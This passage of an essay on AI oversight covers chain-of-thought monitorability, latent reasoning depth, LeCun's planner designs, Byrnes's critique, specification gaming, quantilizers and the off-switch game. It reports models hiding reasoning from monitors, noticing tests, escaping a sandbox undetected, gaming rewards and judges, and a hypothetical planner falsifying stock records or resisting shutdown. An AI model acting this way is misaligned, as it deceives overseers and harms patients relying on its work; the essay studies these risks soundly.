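| System | Layers in sequence | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 100 layers | 100 | 100 |
| The same model, looped twice | 2 × 100 | 200 |
| The same model, feeding its state back 50 times | 51 × 100 | 5,100 |
| Planner: 20-layer predictor, 30-day rollouts, 10 rounds of search | 20 × 30 × 10 | 6,000 |

Researchers at Google DeepMind named this quantity opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a measure that AI companies could publish, as part of a proposal that they disclose how much latent reasoning their designs allow. The measure is only a proxy, because it gives the amount of unwritten sequential work that a system could do, and a network may use its layers well or badly. A low figure also doesn't make a system readable. Dreamer's actor, which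 acts without searching, has little depth but doesn't write out any reasoning.

This became a practical concern in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and The Information reported that it used recurrent depth. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the 41 authors, said that the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would put Astra near the top of the table, far from the planner. Several researchers who had first called the news a disaster were relieved, but they pointed out that companies could still increase the depth.

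If a company did turn it up, someone would need another way to read the model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate such reasoning into text that a monitor can use. Korbak and colleagues mention hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning in words. Both ideas are sensible, but a translation, unlike a chain of thought, is a second model's guess at what the first one computed, and it can be fluent and wrong. Researchers have also started translating the internal activity of ordinary networks this way, and in principle they could try it on a planner's latent states.

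### Agents that keep their plans in files

A stronger version of the case for language relies on more than the chain of thought. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that AI is safer when its beliefs, goals and plans are stored as text. They call such systems language agents. Each one combines a language model with a program and some files. The program records what the agent observes, picks out the relevant entries, asks the model for a plan and stores the plan in the same files. Their main example is Smallville, a 2023 simulation of a town whose inhabitants worked this way. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the neighbours to vote for him. Anyone could learn why he did this by reading his file.

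Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue roughly as follows:

1. The chance that people lose control of very capable AI is proportional to how hard such AI is to align.
2. Much of the difficulty comes from rewards that don't capture what developers want, from training that teaches a different goal than the intended one, and from networks that nobody can interpret.
3. A language agent receives its goal as a sentence, so nobody has to express the goal as a reward.
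4. It can distinguish a goal from the means to it, so it is less likely to learn the wrong goal.
5. Its beliefs and plans are in plain language, so people can explain and predict its actions much as they do with each other.
6. Language agents are therefore much easier to align, and if advanced AI takes this form, the risk falls by about a factor of ten.

The paper illustrates the trouble with rewards with an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over. The paper's example of a wrong goal is an agent that learned to collect shields against monsters in a game and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. The paper bases its starting estimate of the risk on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's probabilities for four conditions that would all have to hold, 0.4 × 0.65 ×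 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. A tenfold reduction would leave about 1%.

The argument has held up only in part. Language agents did become the main form of advanced AI, as hoped, and giving them goals in sentences works well. Developers no longer write a reward for each task, but they still use rewards to train the model that reads those goals, and this training affects what the model does with them. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions in plain English and understood them.

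The claim about beliefs and plans has a different weakness, which researchers call the faithfulness problem. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour. A stockroom agent's file might say "prevent shortages" while the network has learned to lower the shortage count by any means. The file is still useful because a pharmacist can edit it and the agent will read the new version, whereas no one can edit a latent state this way. But reading the file doesn't rule out other influences on the agent's decisions.

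### Measurements from 2025 and early 2026

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts the steps, the steps probably had little effect on it. Korbak and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that reasoning text is an incomplete record of what the network computes.

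They reply that a monitor doesn't need a complete record. If a model admits in one line that it is fiddling the shortage count, the monitor can catch it whatever else the text omits. So researchers increasingly measured monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour, and the results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, at the scale then used, hadn't materially reduced monitorability. It also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it cost more to run.

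METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. Each agent had a main task and a side task to complete without the monitor noticing. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that is weak evidence about the value of full reasoning text, because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning and monitors already caught it very often without them.

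In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could control what their reasoning text contained when asked to. Among the leading models it tested, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in the text that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. This was good news for monitoring, because a model that can't follow a harmless rule about its reasoning text probably can't keep information it wants to hide out of that text either.

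### The decline in 2026

In May, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warned that people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode. Its report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how this would likely happen. A follow-up published on December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

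The biggest change is in what models can do without writing. AISI gives a model competition mathematics problems, allows it no written steps, and estimates how long a strong student would need for the problems the model solves half the time. AISI's early results for Astra appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The December figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

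| Measurement | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten mathematics, September | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.9 minutes |
| Unwritten mathematics, December | about 6 minutes (best earlier model) | about 40 minutes |
| Following instructions about the reasoning text | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 93% |

The two mathematics rows don't match exactly, but both show a roughly seven- to ninefold increase. AISI warned in September that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

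A separate test with a wider range of tasks supports this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same researchers had earlier predicted about 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did especially well on tasks where each step depends on the last, such as following a chain of lookups, where its accuracy was 100%, up from 63%. If Astra's depth really is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, much of this improvement probably comes from using its layers better.

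This estimate is shaky, however. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the task sets, so the estimate relies on ten invented sets of much longer tasks and assumes that Astra would fail them all. That assumption lowers one version of the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% lowers it to about a minute and a half. The results also vary a lot by subject, and the figure for one kind of number puzzle is 15 seconds. The 40-minute figure therefore applies to mathematics problems that the model gets right half the time, and a model that has to be dependable still needs to write out its reasoning on much shorter problems.

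Models' control over their reasoning text has risen just as sharply. OpenAI's own test gives them instructions such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, a researcher asked the model a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the right answer. Control still gets worse as the reasoning gets longer, and 凤凰网科技 reports that models struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on request, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it unasked.

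Models have also become more alert to being tested. In a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less once they knew about a monitor. Korbak and colleagues had described this weakness of relying on a model's propensity to reason in writing. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test, but the clearest sign of such suspicion is the model writing it down. A planner could also learn to distinguish tests from real work, and it would leave no written sign of having done so.

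Whether the decline can be reversed depends on its cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase their control over the chain of thought. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A company can undo an architecture change, but it is unlikely to give up better pretraining. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), however, reports that explicitly training models to be monitorable works, even on those that have become harder to monitor, but it leaves open whether the gains survive further training.

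### How much a planner would give up

Losing readable reasoning would have made the models of 2025 much harder to monitor. If METR's test is representative, a monitor that can't see GPT-5's reasoning misses more than half of what it could catch with it. With a planner, every monitor would have to work without readable reasoning.

How much readable reasoning would be lost by switching from the language models of late 2026 to a planner depends on the length of the task. Deciding whether to order heparin tonight or tomorrow takes a pharmacist a few minutes, and a model like Astra may no longer need to write anything down to do it. For decisions like that, the hospital relies on the model's propensity to explain itself. A scheme to hide shortages from the auditors for six months would take long planning, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking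 text. AISI also considers monitoring still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A planner would be most worrying in these same cases, because it is built to run long searches over possible actions.

Monitors that see only actions are a poor replacement for readable reasoning, at least for language models. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all runs even though the model was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A planner's overseers could also check its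 predictions and costs, so they might do better, but they would have to build those checks first.

A company that switched to planners now would give up a safeguard that still works on long tasks but is getting weaker. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If the trend continues, or if language models start doing most of their reasoning in latent states too, a company that switched a few years from now would lose much less.

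## Specifying a goal for a system that searches for plans

A planner's goal is explicit and stored in one place, although the planner doesn't write out its reasons. The stockroom's cost function charges 100 euros for a missing vial. If the pharmacists decide it should charge 200, an engineer changes that one number and the planner uses it for the next order, with no retraining. Yann LeCun's argument that planners will be safe starts from this difference.

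### LeCun's case for safety by design

In a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he wants AI systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasts this with fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make language models behave as intended. At a conference that July, according to the transcript published with Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he called a prompt "a very weak specification" because what a language model does with it depends entirely on its training. He said a planner would get an objective and a set of guardrails, and could "do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

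This has some merit, because instruction training covers the kinds of request developers thought of, whereas a planner scores every plan it considers, even in a situation nobody foresaw. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) adds that stating an objective is simpler than programming a behaviour, and more robust because the system can find another route when conditions change.

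The 2022 paper splits the cost function C into a fixed part and a learned part:

```
C(s)  = IC(s) + TC(s)
IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + u_k·IC_k(s)
TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + … + v_l·TC_l(s)
```

IC is the intrinsic cost, a measure of the system's "discomfort" in state s. Engineers hard-wire it and later training cannot change it, which LeCun considers necessary to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, he suggests terms for damage, overheating and a low battery, terms for curiosity, and social terms that make human company pleasant and human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints.

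TC is the trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later. A planner needs one because its plans cover only a limited time. If the stockroom planner plans three days ahead, it assigns no cost to low stock on the Tuesday before a long weekend. A critic trained on such Tuesdays that ended in shortages would add a cost straight away. To train the critic, the system stores each state with the intrinsic cost that followed, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that cost. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to direct the system towards a particular subgoal.

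The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails in passing, as terms in the intrinsic cost. Lecture slides by LeCun (2023) put them in a separate box, the "guardrail objective", next to a task objective that measures the distance from the goal. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports examples LeCun gave in August 2025, which include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks of these guardrails as the machine's instincts.

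"By design" overstates what this architecture delivers, for two reasons. First, when a guardrail is one term in a sum, the other terms can outweigh it, so a penalty of 50 euros for a false stock entry won't prevent one that saves 80. "Subject to" suggests a hard limit, which would require different mathematics. Second, hard-wiring protects the formula for the intrinsic cost but not its input, a latent state produced by a learned encoder. If further training changes the encoder, the same formula may start to measure something else. LeCun sees a related danger in the configurator, and warns that letting it adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways could make the basic drives, including guardrails, hard to control. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to choose subgoals.

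Recent events haven't shaken LeCun's confidence. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview, published by Fortune on October 1, in which he blamed the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents on poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This is an odd reason for reassurance, because the systems he wants to build could only do what they are asked to do. It also fits poorly with METR's finding that the agents knew the attack was out of scope. In Seoul on October 12, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. His remark about fine-tuning weakens the contrast he had drawn in Paris.

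### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes accepts that a planner will minimise whatever cost its builders give it. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what cost to write. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The behaviour of a planner like LeCun's depends on its intrinsic cost, so its safety does too.
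2. Several of the proposed drives, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, are easier to satisfy with more control over the surroundings. A robot that wants a full battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it.
3. Drives towards kindness or obedience could counteract this, but nobody has written a cost function that produces either.
4. The obvious approach is to have people rate situations and train a network to imitate the ratings. That network would then have to give sensible scores in situations very unlike the rated ones.
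5. The planner looks for exactly those situations, since any state that the network overrates looks like an excellent result.
6. So the planner will probably end up with strange motives that its builders couldn't have predicted, and with reasons to resist anyone who tries to correct them.

Removing hunger and pain from the list wouldn't help much. A goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and useful systems need goals like that. Curiosity may be impossible to remove. In their 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss it as a way for a system to improve its world model by taking actions whose results it can't yet predict. LeCun's example is an eight-month-old who keeps throwing toys off a highchair to watch them fall. A stockroom planner with that drive could have a reason to let insulin run out for a day, because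 it would learn a great deal from the results.

Byrnes argues that treating a machine well would not be enough to make it a good colleague if it had only drives like hunger and curiosity. Many people with those drives are good colleagues, but people also have innate social drives. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, yet they return kindness only while it benefits them.

He gives the example of people scoring frames of a robot's video from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is in human company, whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain, and whether someone is praising it. Engineers combine the scores into one number, train a network to predict it, and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. The robot could then get nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds on heroin drips, because they would thank it for continuing the drug. It might score even higher by editing a film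 of happy people until some odd texture pushed the score beyond anything real people could produce. The critic has the same weakness because it must predict the cost of plans unlike anything in the system's past.

Byrnes admits that he is guessing at the design, since the paper describes the social drives in only a few sentence fragments. A cleverer design might avoid the heroin drips, so his third step is a claim about what people know how to do now.

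### What LeCun answers, and one repair

LeCun came closest to an answer at the July 2025 conference, where he said that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem" but not infeasible. He expects the first systems to be about as clever as a rat or a cat, which would leave time to make them safe, and he compared the work to decades of improvement in jet engines. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance also has to pass official tests.

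LeCun concedes that the cost function doesn't exist yet, but he and Byrnes disagree about when it has to exist. LeCun treats it as engineering that can proceed alongside everything else. Byrnes compares the project to breeding a new intelligent species and says work should stop until somebody knows how to make the species care about people. Gradual progress is a good reason for optimism about faults that show up early, such as a robot arm that moves too fast. It helps less with deception. A planner that can't represent a pharmacist, for example, can't mislead one, so even if it passes every test, that is little evidence of how a later model that can represent one will behave.

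A proposed repair of LeCun's design adds an "Altruism Controller" to track how much of each plan's score comes from social terms and from terms such as power and resources. A plan for moving an arm may reasonably aim only to save energy, but a plan for the whole day should mostly serve people. If the balance looked unusual for the context, the module would force the system to reconsider at a higher level. The proposal also adds components to the critic that check whether a plan respects ethics, scientific reasoning and much else. Byrnes replied that he had no idea, even vaguely, what code would correspond to those components.

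The controller itself is easier to picture and would be useful as an alarm. But it compares the sizes of scores, so if the social score is wrong, a plan that exploits the mistake will look very altruistic. Its proposer concedes that the controller could fail unexpectedly, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could also tamper with the controller.

### How search finds the errors in a score

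Byrnes's fifth step is a fact about statistics, and it holds for planners with no drives at all. Suppose a planner compares many plans that are all equally good. Its cost function is slightly wrong about each one, with random errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) of standard deviation s. The planner picks the plan with the best score, which is the one the cost function flatters most. The average error across all the plans is zero, but the winner's is not:

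| Plans compared | Winner's expected error, normal errors | Winner's expected error, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 3.7s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 40s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 1,250s |

With normal errors, a thousand times more search makes the winner's error only about 50% larger. That error is fairly harmless when plans also differ in true value. If the true values have the same spread as the errors, the winner among a million plans looks 6.9s better than average and is really 3.4s better. The real gain is half what the planner predicted, but still larger than it would have been with less search.

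The last column uses a distribution whose typical errors are about as large but whose extreme errors are far more common. (It is Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom and scale s.) The chance of an error above x times s falls roughly like 1/(2x²) when x is large, so about one plan in 20,000 has a score that is too high by more than 100 times s. The winning plan is then almost always the one with the biggest error. Its true value will be close to average, and further search makes the score more wrong without making the plan any better.

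Loopholes produce errors of the second kind. The stockroom planner can write to the inventory database, which it must do to record deliveries, and its cost function counts shortages from that database. Using the costs and the three days from the earlier example:

| Plan | Cost according to the record | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order nothing | 3,010 | 3,010 |
| Order 30 tomorrow evening | 90 | 90 |
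| Order nothing and mark every request as filled | 10 | 3,010 |

Falsifying the record saves 80 euros compared with the best honest plan, and patients go without 30 vials. A penalty above 80 euros for false entries would make the planner choose the honest plan, but the cost function uses only the record, so it can't identify which entries are false. If one plan in 10,000 includes such an entry, a planner that samples 1,000 plans has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a planner that samples a million finds about a hundred. Doubling the computing budget, normally the easiest way to improve a planner, therefore makes this failure more likely.

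Random sampling is less likely to find plans that the cost function wrongly scores well than the method LeCun prefers, which improves a plan by following the slope of the cost function downhill. Researchers use much the same calculation to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misjudges them badly.

A language model trained with reinforcement learning can also exploit a faulty reward, but the search happens during training, so developers can test the trained model and may catch the problem before release. A planner searches every time it acts, so it can find a new loophole even in its third year at the hospital. However, an engineer who spots the loophole can close it the same day by editing C.

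### Cases from games and robots

The best-known example of specification gaming comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to earn the game's points, which players collect by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive its boat in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% higher than human players.

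Planners have done similar things. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote one for Nintendo games that inferred its objective from a recording of someone playing, by finding which numbers in the console's memory tended to go up. It then tried sequences of button presses in an emulator, which served as a perfect world model, and chose those that raised these numbers. It played parts of Super Mario Bros. quite well. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and just before losing it paused the game and left it paused.

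A learned score can also fail because it depends on what people see. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used human ratings of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The system learned instead to place the hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The stockroom's false entries would mislead people in the same way.

The cost function may even be correct while the planner exploits mistakes in Pred. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber documented this in their 2018 paper *World Models*, where an agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the shooting game Doom. It trained entirely inside the world model. With the model's predictions set to be nearly free of randomness, the agent found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting, and could make a fireball vanish as it formed. None of this worked in the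 real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then raised the randomness, which made such tricks unreliable. The scores are the number of time steps survived, with a maximum of 2,100:

| Randomness setting | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest setting, the agent did almost perfectly in its world model but slightly worse in reality than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. Later methods address the problem more directly by training several world models and penalising plans on which they disagree. LeCun's 2022 paper similarly allows the planner to minimise the variance of the cost as well as its average. Curiosity works against these methods because it rewards the system for going where its predictions are uncertain, which is where a plan's score is least trustworthy.

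Even a highly skilled system can have errors that an opponent can exploit. KataGo, a Go program that combines search with a learned estimate of who is winning, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find positions that KataGo misjudges, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences, and newly trained opponents beat them all. A planner with a faulty cost function doesn't need an opponent to search for its errors, because it does so itself when it looks for the plans with the lowest cost.

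### Goals scored by a language model

Several people have suggested replacing the hand-written objective with a language model's judgment. The planner would describe each candidate plan's predicted result to the language model, which would rate how well it fits what the pharmacists wanted. Given an accurate description, the language model would recognise "order nothing and mark every request as filled" as fraud, because it has learned from text what people usually mean by their requests, and the planner has no such knowledge.

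Describing a goal in a sentence works in simple settings. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Juan Rocamonde and colleagues used a vision-language model to score images of a simulated humanoid by how well they matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". With no other reward, the humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, but it failed to learn to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Larger vision-language models gave better results.

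Another option is to have the language model write the cost function as code, which people can read. Eureka, a 2023 system from NVIDIA and several universities, did this with GPT-4 for 29 simulated robot tasks, and its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of them. But Eureka generated many candidate rewards and kept those that did best on a measure of success that people had already supplied. Such a measure is easy to write for a robot spinning a pen, but the original problem was that we didn't have one for an honest, well-run stockroom.

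A language model used to score plans is also a learned function, and search will find its errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model's scores as the true scores, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimised outputs to score well on the imitations. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Larger imitations trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the true score declined.

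Sometimes the loophole is as absurd as the one *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes. During a training run, a model stopped solving problems and wrote only stock openings like "Thought process:", because the language model grading it often marked them correct. The judge could even accept a lone colon. Judges have improved since, and a trick this crude is easy to block once noticed. The errors that matter are those that remain after a patch, and the planner will be better at finding them than the people who wrote the patch.

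How much harm the remaining errors do depends on whether they are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, studied the usual safeguard in preference training, a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. They proved that when errors have thin tails, relaxing the penalty lets the true value keep rising. With heavy tails, a model can get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the pretrained model. They also measured the errors of some real reward models and found them consistent with thin tails. This is encouraging for language models trained on human preferences, but less so for planners, which search over physical actions and database edits that no rater has seen.

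In the stockroom, the judge also needs an accurate description of what each plan would do. If it receives only the predicted inventory record, a falsified record will look excellent. The description has to cover what will happen to the vials and the patients, so someone must translate the planner's latent states into words, and that translation may add its own errors, which the search could exploit.

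### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Another approach limits the search instead of changing the score. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a system that starts with a base distribution, meaning a list of plans with the probability that a trusted person would choose each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks from those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. If the trusted person is a pharmacist and q is 1%, the system chooses as the pharmacist would in the best-scoring 1% of cases.

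Discarding 99% of the distribution and scaling up the rest makes any remaining plan at most 100 times likelier than it was. That gives a guarantee for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of:

```
expected harm from the quantilizer  ≤  (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution
```

If one plan in 10,000 that a pharmacist might choose involves a false entry, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most 1% of the time. An ordinary planner sampling a million plans from the same distribution picks one almost every time. The quantilizer's plans score lower on average, however. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1% of plans average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing plans gives a higher expected score with the same guarantee.

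The guarantee weakens with repetition. A 1% chance every evening comes to about a 97% chance of at least one false entry in a year, compared with under 4% for the pharmacist. A scheme that requires three decisions in a row could become a million (100³) times more likely if the system quantilizes each decision separately. Choosing a policy for the whole year at once avoids this, but then the base distribution has to cover year-long policies. If one bad plan is enough to cause a catastrophe, 100 times a pharmacist's risk may already be too much.

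A quantilizer's safety also depends on its base distribution. If that distribution consists of random clicks in the ordering system, the best 1% are still random clicks, and we have no reason to think they are safe. This remedy suits language models because pretraining on text gives them a distribution over what people would write and do. They already use a rough version of it when they sample n answers and keep the best. This makes any answer at most n times more likely than it was before, so a best-of-100 search has the same bound as a quantilizer with q at 1%. A planner trained on video has no such distribution over orders, emails or database edits. The hospital could build one from its old order records, but these would cover only ordinary decisions, and people mostly want a planner for unusual ones.

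### Learning the goal from people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a definite objective at all. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it, an argument he had worked out with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game*.

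Suppose the planner has found a cheap bulk order. It estimates an 80% chance that the pharmacists would welcome the order, a benefit worth 50 euros, and a 20% chance that it has misread what they want and the order would do 100 euros' worth of damage.

| What the planner does | If the order is good (80%) | If the order is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the order | +50 | −100 | +20 |
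| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and lets the pharmacist decide | +50 | 0 | +40 |

Asking the pharmacist is best because the pharmacist has information the planner lacks. The planner will leave the stop button alone without a guardrail, since someone pressing it is evidence that the order was bad.

The result assumes that the pharmacist judges correctly. If they err with probability e in either direction, asking is worth 40 − 60e, so the planner should ignore any pharmacist who is wrong more than a third of the time. The advantage of asking also shrinks as the planner learns. Once it is 99% sure that the order is good, it should ask only a pharmacist who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. But that confidence can be unjustified. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences, which is the kind people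 most need to be able to shut down, can become confident in the wrong goal and then resist shutdown.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a further difficulty with learning preferences from behaviour. A pharmacist who often orders heparin at the last minute may value low stock, or may be forgetful. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and the simpler one isn't reliably the right one. People would usually settle the question by saying something like "sorry, I forgot again". A planner that can read has much more evidence about what people want than one that only watches them.

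Russell's proposal is compatible with search and with a learned world model, but it requires the machine to be uncertain about its objective, which conflicts with LeCun's intrinsic cost. LeCun makes this cost immutable so that it can't drift, and a planner that is certain of its cost would learn nothing about its goal from seeing a pharmacist reach for the stop button. LeCun's guardrail of subservience to humans would have to make the planner stop, and he hasn't yet described how to compute it.

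## Whether a learned world model uses concepts people share

A cost function needs something in the planner's latent state to measure. Suppose the pharmacists want to charge the planner 10,000 euros whenever a patient is harmed. If the latent state is a thousand unlabelled numbers, an engineer has to supply another function, h:

```
C(s) = 10,000 × h(s) + other costs
h(s) = chance, judging from latent state s, that a patient is harmed
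```

Finding h is much harder than choosing the 10,000. The world model may have no concept of harm, because predicting its data didn't require one. Even if it has one, the engineer may attach h to something that often accompanies harm, such as a complaint. The planner also applies h to predicted states, so h has to work on situations that haven't happened.

For physical quantities, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give an exact test. There must be a translation v from latent states to physical variables, and it must fit the predictions:

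```
v(Pred(s)) = Phys(v(s))
```

A translation from a world model's latent state into a concept people use has to agree with the true physics. If the translation reads 30 vials from tonight's latent state and the wards use 20, it has to read 10 from the predicted state for tomorrow. Peper and colleagues surveyed existing world models and found none that fully passes this test. Harm is even harder to test, because nobody has an equation for it to check the translation against.

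### When the picture of the world changes

Peter de Blanc (2011) described an early version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. De Blanc imagined an agent that adopts a better ontology than the one its programmers used to define its goal. For example, an agent meant to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms. That definition becomes a problem if the agent's new physics contains no clearly defined atoms.

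His solution is to translate each new state into a set of probabilities over old states, and to score the new state by the average value of those old ones. A good translation lets either model imitate the other, so that both predict the same results of actions and the same sensor readings. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. A computer search found this translation:

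| New location | Old location it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translation preserves the goal, so the agent walks to the new right end. But if the goal had been to stand at old location 3, the translation would have given full value to new location 4 and about half to new location 3. The structure of the two models doesn't determine whether the programmers meant the spot one step from the right end, which is now location 4, or the spot two steps from the left end, which is still location 3.

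De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. The method also starts from an ontology that the programmers understand, which a planner trained on video never had.

### The pointers problem

The corridor agent wanted something that its sensors could confirm. People mostly want things that no sensor shows directly, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth built an argument on this in *The Pointers Problem*:

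1. People describe the world in terms of things they infer, such as illnesses and other people's happiness.
2. What they value depends on those inferred things. A pharmacist wants a discharged patient to recover even if she never hears of him again.
3. She wants him to recover in fact. Tricking her into believing it wouldn't be good enough.
4. But these things are part of her world model, and some of them may match nothing in reality. Somebody could value the happiness of ghosts.
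5. So a machine that is supposed to help her first has to work out what, if anything, her concepts refer to in the world or in its own world model.

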